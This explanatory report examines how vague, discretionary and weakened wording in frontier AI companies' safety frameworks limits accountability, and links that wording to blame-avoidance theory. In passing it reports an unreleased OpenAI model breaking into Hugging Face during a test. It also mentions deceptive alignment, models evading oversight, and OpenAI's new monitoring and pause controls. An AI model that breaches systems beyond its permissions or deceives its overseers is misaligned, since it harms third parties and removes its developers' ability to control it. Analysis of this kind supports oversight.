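# Vague Language in Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Blame Avoidance, Strategic Ambiguity and Accountability

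## What frontier AI safety commitments are and what makes one checkable

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises about how the developers of the most capable AI models will keep those models from causing severe harm. Examples include help with building a biological weapon, automated attacks on computer systems, and a model acting outside its developer's control. Companies began publishing these promises in 2023. Governments have since collected several sets of them, and California and the European Union now attach legal duties to some. Companies have also softened a number of them, and in many cases the original wording was too loose for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept its word.

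"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so what it covers changes as the technology advances. It also depends on how a commitment is worded. The voluntary commitments that seven companies signed at the White House in July 2023 covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that when eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had made. A company a year behind its rivals could have kept releasing models that the July wording didn't cover, whereas the September wording covered its next flagship.

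### Frameworks, pledges and legal duties

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The company writes the framework, runs the tests, interprets the results and can revise the framework later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this arrangement as self-referential in every component, with no institution able to compel a company to change, delay or withdraw a release.

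A pledge is a text that companies sign with a government. This adds a party that might complain if a company breaks the pledge, but usually little else. Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 White House pledges had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies carried them out. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

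A legal duty is one that a public authority can punish a company for breaking. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law lets each company decide most of what its framework says. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). What would count as a violation also remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

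A company may make promises of different legal force in different documents, so readers need to know which document a promise comes from to judge its force. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the legal document significantly thinner than the voluntary one. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework.

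### The if-then structure

Most frameworks center on a conditional commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay release or further training if necessary to achieve this. The commitment consists of a capability threshold (the level of dangerous ability that triggers the duty), a test for whether a model has reached it, a safeguard, and a promise to pause if the safeguard isn't ready.

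Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. A model reaches the threshold if it could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. An ideal test would give novices basic equipment and access to the model, tell them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use stand-ins, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute or, most often, sets of questions on biology and chemistry. These are easier than the real task, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model has reached the threshold.

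The example has two safeguards. The developer must release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and store it so that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A developer that can't do both should not release or even keep such a model until it can, which probably means stopping training once warning signs appear.

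Part of the appeal is political, because people who think the dangerous capability is imminent and people who think it will never arrive can support the same commitment. The second group expects it to require little beyond the testing.

Outsiders can find it hard to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the threshold is usually a real-world ability ("significantly help" a novice build a weapon) and the test result is a score. Under a framework, the company normally judges whether the score demonstrates the ability. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a small coding-model developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other companies with frameworks. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying they offer "important flexibility" while the science is young.

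As of December 2025, METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

### Six parts of a checkable commitment

A commitment is checkable if an outsider can establish whether the company kept it. A full one specifies who acts, what they do, at what measurable trigger, by when, who verifies, and what follows a breach. Here is an invented pause commitment with all six:

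> If any model that Company A is training scores 60% or more on Test T, Company A's chief executive will stop all training of that model within 48 hours and not resume it until the safeguards in Annex 1 are in place. Auditor B, who runs the test and can read the company's computing logs, will publish a finding within 30 days on whether training stopped. Company A will pay the state $10 million for each day of training after the deadline.

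If the commitment doesn't name an actor and reads "all training will stop", an outsider can still find out whether training stopped, but can't establish whose job it was to stop it. The safety team, the chief executive and the board can each say it was another's job. Stelling and colleagues often found it unclear in real frameworks who has the final decision or a veto.

A commitment that names the actor is still hard to check if the act is vague. If a company promises to "take appropriate measures", then keeps training its model and adds some monitoring, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the commitment. The EU's Code of Practice uses almost the same phrase for a signatory whose risks are not acceptable, though it also bars the signatory from proceeding until the risks are acceptable.

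If a commitment has no measurable trigger, outsiders can't tell whether the company ever had to act on it. In its framework, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if "we identify a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate". The promise is firmly worded and the required action is reasonably clear, but Microsoft's own staff decide whether the condition is met. If Microsoft never pauses, outsiders can't tell whether it faced no such risk or declined to identify one.

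If a commitment to stop training has no deadline, an observer who learns that training is still running can't tell whether the company has broken it. Magic's policy has a precise trigger but a vague deadline. Once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before "substantial further model development", but it's unclear when development becomes substantial.

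Who verifies a commitment matters most for pauses, because training happens inside the company's own data centres. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model had hit a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR excerpted in December 2025 calls for a halt to "further development" at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. An outsider would have to rely on OpenAI to learn whether pausing "some internal work" amounts to that halt and how long the pause lasted.

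Without a penalty, an outsider can still establish that a company broke its commitment, but not what the company stood to lose, and hence how much to rely on the promise beforehand. Penalties belong more to accountability than to checking, but they matter here because few people have a reason to carry out a check that has no consequences. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule that it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures lying. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. No outside body had the power to rule on that reply before the release or to impose a penalty. The episode is also a reason to write "any model" into the commitment's trigger.

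Researchers have drawn up similar lists for other purposes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces how frameworks change between versions and counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength of obligation, disclosure or consequence. The six parts used here are similar, but they include a deadline and a verifier because the question is whether anyone could check the promise as well as whether its text has changed. Wang and colleagues require only a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that the company had met it. The 2023 White House pledges did not meet even that standard. For instance, companies promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues had to write 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own before they could score any company.

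### Vague, ambiguous, discretionary, conditional and weak wording

These documents contain different kinds of unsatisfactory wording, which critics tend to group together as vague. Distinguishing them is useful because they have different remedies, and one kind isn't necessarily a fault.

Wording is vague when it has no clear boundary. Standard examples are "severe" harm and "acceptable" risk. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a further risk assessment when a new version of a model brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. It later said it had run additional ones.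 A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher takes as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model. A score that more than doubles looks like a clear case of a material increase, but the framework doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as "material", so an outsider can't prove from the score alone that the policy required a new assessment.

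Ambiguous wording has more than one reading, each of which may be precise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards against a model going rogue when the model poses a high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model in that category, apparently without those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's position that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, and that its own wording had been "ambiguous". Whether OpenAI broke its framework therefore depends on whether high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, denied that the wording was ambiguous. A drafter can fix ambiguity by adding a sentence, but fixing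 vagueness may require a measurement that doesn't exist. OpenAI concedes, for example, that it has no definitive test for a model's ability to work independently for long periods.

Discretionary wording is clear but leaves the choice to the company. Zhu codes obligations on a scale from "must" down to "may". xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so it complies whether or not it uses them. Discretion can also come later in the process. OpenAI's framework uses firm language about safeguards but gives the company's leadership the final decision, including the power to accept "any residual risks".

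A conditional commitment can still be checkable, as long as an outsider can observe the condition. Outsiders can observe a benchmark score, at least in principle. The condition in a competitor clause, which makes a safeguard depend on what rival companies do, is much harder to observe. For example, Meta's framework calls for a halt to development when a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. To judge whether Meta should have stopped, an outsider would need to know what everyone else's models can do.

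xAI's honesty rule is the best example of a commitment that is precise and weak. A model could lie in 49 of every 100 trials and pass. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%, just under the limit. Anyone with access to the model and the benchmark could confirm compliance, which would tell them very little about whether the model was honest enough to trust.

The wording of a commitment is good evidence about accountability, but only indirect evidence about how safely a company builds its models. A company may do more than it writes down, and it has a reason to write less, since detailed commitments create legal exposure. It may also do less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual published summary of a model's tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Without independent audits,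 outsiders can't tell whether a company with a detailed document is more careful than one with a thin document. Stelling and colleagues add that loose wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, given how new the methods are, but causes trouble once regulators and the public use the framework to hold the company to account.

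## How company safety frameworks have changed since 2023

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The leading companies have since revised their frameworks, generally adding more kinds of risk and more procedure. But some promises have lost numbers, named decision-makers or the word "will". Much of the vague wording was there from the start, and it may have a different explanation from wording that companies loosened later.

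### What the frameworks committed companies to in 2025

Stelling and colleagues, writing for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing risks, treating risks, and governing the process. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion and published all 780 scores with their reasoning.

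The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal that other industries took decades to approach. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Some of those provisions may be empty promises, however. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the leading five, and such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

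The gap between typical and best practice varies by area, which is relevant to why the wording is loose. A framework combining the companies' best governance provisions would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Banks and nuclear operators routinely have risk officers and internal auditors, so immature science is a poor excuse for leaving them out. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. In risk analysis, even combining the best provisions would yield only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt known governance practices, whereas the practices needed for risk analysis may not exist yet.

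The weakest part of the companies' risk analysis is the risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, ideally stated as a probability and severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining one in terms outsiders could verify. If a company never states how much risk it accepts, outsiders can't check whether it stays within that limit, and it can raise the limit in a later version without anyone being able to point to the change.

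Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" that leave the company discretion over pausing, and executives usually have the final say. Companies tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than name them in advance. They are more specific about protecting a model from theft, where the best provisions reach 74%, than about preventing misuse after release, where they reach 40%. Computer security has established protocols that companies can copy, so this difference fits the view that some of the vagueness reflects a lack of knowledge.

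The scores have several weaknesses. The scorers marked "may" below "will", so a low total is not independent evidence that discretionary wording does harm. They also had to judge whether a framework addressed a point "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%), and they gave credit for describing a process even if it was badly designed. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Finally, the scores cover the 2025 texts and predate Google DeepMind's latest revision, a new OpenAI document and Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause unilaterally.

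### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind lists versions of its Frontier Safety Framework from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation.

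The wording also loosened most in Version 3.0. The first two columns below draw on Stelling and colleagues' comparison and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and the last draws on its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Subject | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI speeding up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Same as 3.0 |
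| Safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | "may be updated" |
| Who reviews it | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | Same as 3.0 |
| Rivals' weaker safeguards | No provision | Can count toward accepting a risk | Same as 3.0 |

The earlier text was less firm than it looks beside its replacement, because the "e.g." before "2x" made the doubling only an example. But it gave outsiders a number and a baseline period to base an argument on, and the replacement has neither.

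Google DeepMind (2025) described these edits as an improvement, saying it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. A definition that excludes lesser threats can still become harder to measure. Stelling and colleagues scored the new definitions lower because they were less precise.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision made some commitments stricter and others looser. Among the stricter changes, it added a tier of lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. It also raised the recommended security for its biological, cyber and manipulation thresholds from level 2 to "level 2+", on a scale based on one from the research institute RAND. The additional measures may include background checks on staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock incident response.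 Version 3.0 had called the company's whole approach to misaligned models "illustrative only". Google DeepMind now promises periodic risk assessments for models that could evade basic oversight, and extra safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. A smaller edit that may matter as much concerns models that have reached a threshold. In September 2025 such a model counted as acceptable "if, for example," it met certain conditions. The revision removed "for example", so the conditions now read as requirements.

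The same revision made it harder to tell when Google DeepMind's framework requires a new risk assessment. Version 3.0 required one for a "material increase in performance", and that wording was in force when Google updated Deep Think in February 2026. Google DeepMind now promises a new assessment only if it also believes that the increase could materially undermine its case for the model's safety. It has added routine checks for such increases, but an outsider can no longer prove that an assessment was due just by proving that an increase was material. The company also replaced a promise that the framework "will be updated" at least once a year with a promise that it "will be reviewed".

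### xAI, Meta and the 2026 safety index

xAI's framework changed most clearly between the draft of February 2025 and the final version of August 2025. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards. In the final version, it says only that it "may" give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also promised in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in the final version this became "may notify". Stelling and colleagues found that "may" had replaced "would" throughout.

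The draft also contained capability thresholds that the final text lacks. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and xAI published the final text the next month. The timing suggests that xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but it may have had other reasons, and the draft had not taken effect. The final text was not entirely vague, since it included the numerical limit on how often a model may lie.

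The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest outside assessment for 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, used public documents and a company survey to collect evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts graded each domain from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. The grades cover much more than framework wording, and the reviewers chose their own weights. Several reviewers also campaign for stricter AI policy, so their evaluative language deserves more caution than the facts they cite.

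Anthropic received the highest overall grade. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, with a failing grade. The index faults xAI for having no procedure that links a breached threshold to a release decision. Without one, even a precise threshold is of little use, and the index describes xAI's thresholds as "effectively non-binding".

Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Stelling and colleagues gave its first framework, published in early 2025, the top score for risk modeling, 41%, because it describes specific scenarios, such as a model taking over a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. By mid-2026 Meta had published a fuller text with more on identifying and modeling threats. The Future of Life Institute credits the newer text with provisions on loss of control, but still asks Meta for measurable thresholds and some way of auditing the framework.

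The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited conditions that depend on competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". However, the changes differed considerably in size. Anthropic removed its unilateral promise, whereas OpenAI's framework still contains an instruction to halt.

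### OpenAI's two documents

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for safeguards in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the text did become more exact in some respects. OpenAI defined severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It set out five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track, and reduced its scale from four levels to two, High and Critical, because the lower two had played no part in its decisions. It also included a change log.

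OpenAI also removed or downgraded other parts of its 2023 framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the original had a dedicated workstream for finding new kinds of risk, and they now give no company a score above 10% in that area. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into a category for further research and removed persuasion from the framework, saying that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and needs society-wide remedies. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument "entirely unpersuasive", arguing that the need for wider remedies doesn't excuse the developer from having its own.

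The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more mixed. It praised the new structure and the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the first version had barely mentioned. But it concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally didn't state how sure it had to be that a safeguard works.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, covers more ground than the older document and sets a much lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also describes how the company reports safety incidents to the authorities. It brings back a category close to persuasion, now called harmful manipulation, though OpenAI describes its approach to it as exploratory and sets no graded tiers.

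The new document is less strict than the older framework about halting development. Its top cyber tier repeats the older framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but its table of tiers does not call for a halt in development at that level. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The instruction to halt is in the older framework, which is voluntary and which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

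### Whether a Critical rating stopped training

In August 2026 OpenAI came close to testing that instruction to halt. Under a literal reading of the instruction, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard", even if they don't work yet. But the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

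In an accident during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some training of Astra, a different model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security controls.

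Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, along with a significant number of other tasks. Some training of Astra was continuing under the new controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

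The formal rating didn't trigger the pause, because the large run had restarted four days before the rating. The preliminary finding did stop some work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that tasks that fell short of the new safeguards stayed paused until OpenAI had brought them into compliance. The two-week pause in training is harder to attribute. The halt in the framework depends on a model's capability, not on an accident. In August OpenAI named both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but in September it described the pause as a response to the break-in, meant to harden its training systems.

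This is still some of the best evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. OpenAI acted when it couldn't rule out the Critical level rather than waiting for proof, and it reports high costs and delays to its research. The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. But OpenAI kept developing Astra and released it within four weeks of the first warning. The rating seems to have changed the conditions under which the company continued. Whether continuing complied with the framework depends on whether the controls announced on 7 August amounted to a "Critical standard", which the framework leaves OpenAI to specify.

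OpenAI also did not meet its own expectation, stated in April 2025, that it would update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026 it still described the update as future work, and it announced no new version with the rating. This did not break a promise, because OpenAI had written "we expect" rather than "we will".

OpenAI's practice had moved ahead of its written framework. Under the new monitoring system, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies who must act, what they must do and by when, which makes it more exact than the halt in the framework. OpenAI wrote it after failing to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety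 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

A company can also change its practice without changing the text of its framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains. Comparing versions of the framework could not show which account is correct.

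### Recurring clauses and when they appeared

Six kinds of clause recur across these documents, and each gives the company room to decide later. Some were there from the start, and companies added others when they revised the documents.

| Clause | Example | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary verb | xAI "may notify" law enforcement | August 2025, replacing a draft promise of immediate notice |
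| Undefined adjective | OpenAI implements "appropriate safety mitigations" | May 2026, in the document's first edition |
| Competitor clause | Google DeepMind counts rivals' weaker safeguards toward accepting a risk | September 2025, by revision |
| Safeguards specified later | Google DeepMind "may" determine specific mitigations once a model reaches a threshold | Stated outright in April 2026 |
| Unnamed decision-maker | Google DeepMind refers to an "appropriate governance function" | September 2025, replacing three named councils |
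| Right to revise | Google DeepMind "may change our approach over time" | In some form since version 1.0, in May 2024 |

Competitor clauses differ a lot in how far they let a company relax its safeguards. Google DeepMind reasons that when a rival's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low", and it sets no minimum for its own safeguards in that case. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, stay more protective than the rival, and acknowledge the change publicly. Outsiders could check at least the public acknowledgment.

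Stelling and colleagues report a concern that such clauses let standards fall across companies, since each company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline for the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has replied that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage while less careful ones go ahead. Both could be right, in which case the companies have a coordination problem that none can solve by redrafting its own framework.

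The right to revise is easier to defend, because a company that has learned its test is useless should be able to replace it. But readers should be able to tell whether a company revised its framework because it learned something or because it wanted to weaken a commitment. OpenAI's change log helps with this, as does the long public explanation Anthropic gave when it removed its pause promise. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, although Google DeepMind did give a brief reason for its new threshold definitions.

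There is some evidence that companies have weakened their wording over time, but it is narrow. Stelling and colleagues' detailed comparison covers one revision at each of two companies, and xAI's earlier text was a draft. The evidence that commitments are vague is much broader. No company in their sample scored even 25% on stating how much risk it accepts. Almost all had thin safeguards against losing control of a model, with a median score of 6%, and companies tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than steps they would take. Growing competition might explain why Google DeepMind dropped a number or why xAI changed "would" to "may", but it is less obvious how it would explain why no company ever put a number on the risk it accepts.

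## Blame avoidance and how it shapes company safety frameworks

One explanation for wording that was vague from the start is that companies write with future blame in mind. Political scientists call this blame avoidance and have studied it in governments since the 1980s. It means acting to make others less likely to hold you responsible for a harm or failure, or to reduce the consequences for you if they do.

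Blame avoidance theory fits safety frameworks almost too easily, because nearly any vague sentence makes someone harder to blame. It is harder to establish whether vague wording reduces blame in practice, and whether companies choose it for that reason.

### How politicians avoid blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. This is because voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains (negativity bias). A politician whose policy helps one group exactly as much as it hurts another can therefore expect to lose support overall. Weaver described eight strategies politicians use to avoid blame.

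| Strategy | What the politician does |
|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keeps a costly choice from coming up for decision |
| Redefine the issue | Recasts the choice so that it has no obvious losers |
| Throw good money after bad | Spends money to shield a group from a loss |
| Pass the buck | Makes someone else take the decision |
| Find a scapegoat | Blames someone else for the result |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Switches to the popular side |
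| Circle the wagons | Shares the decision so widely that nobody stands out |
| "Stop me before I kill again" | Gives up the power to choose |

The last strategy produces firmer rules, so the wish to avoid blame doesn't always lead to loose wording. For instance, if a law raises pensions automatically with inflation, politicians have no yearly decision to defend.

*The Blame Game* (Hood, 2011) uses broader categories and applies them to public organizations at every level, including those that never face an election. Presentational strategies change what people think about an event, through excuses, spin or silence. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, for example by delegating a task or sharing it with partners. Policy strategies change the organization's rules and routines to reduce its exposure to blame. Hood doesn't treat all blame avoidance as harmful, since arguments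 over blame can help establish who was responsible.

Anticipatory blame avoidance happens before any public accusation, when officials try to keep an event from becoming a scandal or to limit the damage a scandal would do. For example, officials who decide on early parole for dangerous prisoners often rely on expert commissions, which they can blame if a released prisoner commits another crime. Reactive blame avoidance begins once the accusation is public. By then, delegating a task or rewriting a rule usually looks evasive, so officials mostly have to argue, apologize or announce an inquiry.

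An official who uses an anticipatory strategy, such as handing a decision to somebody else, can't easily claim credit if the decision goes well. Officials therefore probably use these strategies most where failures are likely and attract a lot of attention.

A safety framework is mostly anticipatory, since the company writes it before any disaster, but its wording affects how the company can answer criticism later. When critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards, the company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It could give that reply only because of how it had written the framework. There is no evidence that OpenAI made the wording ambiguous on purpose, but careless drafting would have helped it just as much.

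### Whether delegation and wording reduce blame

*Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) tested how delegating a public service affects the blame politicians receive when it fails. The 1,000 participants, all in England, saw three photographs of badly maintained streets in an imaginary place called Normaltown and were told that local politicians funded the work. They rated the streets 8.57 out of 100 on average, so the failure was obvious. Each participant then read one of four descriptions of how Normaltown managed its streets, with 250 people assigned to each, and rated how much the politicians were to blame from 0 to 100.

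| Who manages street maintenance | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| No information | 75.44 |
| The politicians themselves | 80.60 |
| A unit inside the local government | 76.44 |
| A private firm under contract | 77.90 |

Telling people that politicians managed the work raised blame by 5.16 points compared with telling them nothing about management (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 8.80). Delegation to an internal unit lowered blame by 4.16 points compared with management by politicians (0.53 to 7.80). The private contract lowered it by 2.70 points, which could easily be chance. Neither kind of delegation brought blame below the level among people told nothing about management.

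The difference between internal delegation and contracting was not statistically significant either, so these results don't show that only internal delegation works. The effects were small. The largest was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the descriptions explained about 1% of the variation in blame. Even in the most favorable condition, people rated the politicians' blame at about 75 out of 100.

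*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in the original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea, with 3,600 participants in all. Unlike the original study, it found that contracting out reduced blame, though the effects of delegation were typically weaker in East Asia. James and colleagues had suggested that English participants blamed politicians for choosing a private firm. In one poll they cite, 40% of citizens were concerned about private companies' involvement in public services, against 27% for charities and voluntary organizations. If that suggestion is right, an AI company's ability to shift blame to an outside testing firm will depend on what people think of that firm.

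Experiments on broken promises also have mixed results. *Asymmetric Accountability* reports two online experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 participants, that used a government's real election pledges. Broken pledges often affected people's opinion of the government more than fulfilled ones, as negativity bias would predict. But *When do broken campaign promises matter?*, which covers four experiments with 7,030 participants in two countries, found that broken promises had little effect on ratings of a leader's overall performance, though they lowered the leader's rating on the issue concerned. They had limited effect on people who already held strong views of the leader, and people made excuses for leaders on their own side.

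These findings are compatible, because people may weigh a broken promise more heavily than a kept one but give little weight to either. An AI company might lose few users over a missed evaluation if they like its products.

Ambiguous wording can also reduce blame. In one preregistered survey experiment, voters punished a politician significantly less for failing to deliver when his original statement had been ambiguous. Shifting blame after the event looks less promising, since survey experiments about executives in a crisis have found that accepting responsibility protects public support better than blaming subordinates.

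The street experiment probably understates how much vague wording can help a company. All the participants had seen the damaged streets, so the only open question was whom to blame. Vague wording in a safety framework mostly helps before that question arises, by making it hard to show that the company broke any promise.

### Which accusation each clause blocks

After something goes wrong, critics can accuse a company of breaking its promise. They can also accuse it of negligence, meaning it took too little care, whatever it had promised. Or they can say the wrong person made the decision, such as an executive who bypassed the safety staff. Recurring clauses in company frameworks block different accusations, and most don't block all three.

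| Clause | Closest strategy | Accusation it blocks | Accusation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary verb | Policy: a rule nobody can break | Broken promise | Negligence |
| Undefined adjective | Policy, then a presentational argument over meaning | Broken promise | Negligence |
| Competitor clause | Circling the wagons | Negligence, and broken promise if safeguards fall | Wrong decision-maker |
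| Safeguards specified later | Limiting the agenda, by postponement | Broken promise, until the company specifies them | Negligence |
| Unnamed decision-maker | Agency | Wrong decision-maker | Broken promise by the company as a whole |
| Right to revise | Redefining the issue | Broken promise, after the revision | Negligence, and any earlier breach |

Discretionary wording protects a company from the charge that it broke a promise, but leaves it exposed to a charge of negligence. xAI, for example, says it "may notify" law enforcement in certain cases. If it learned of a threat and stayed silent, critics couldn't say that it broke its word, but they could say that it had considered this very situation, knew it could call the police, and chose not to. If xAI had instead committed to a firm rule and followed it, it would have a defense even if something still went wrong.

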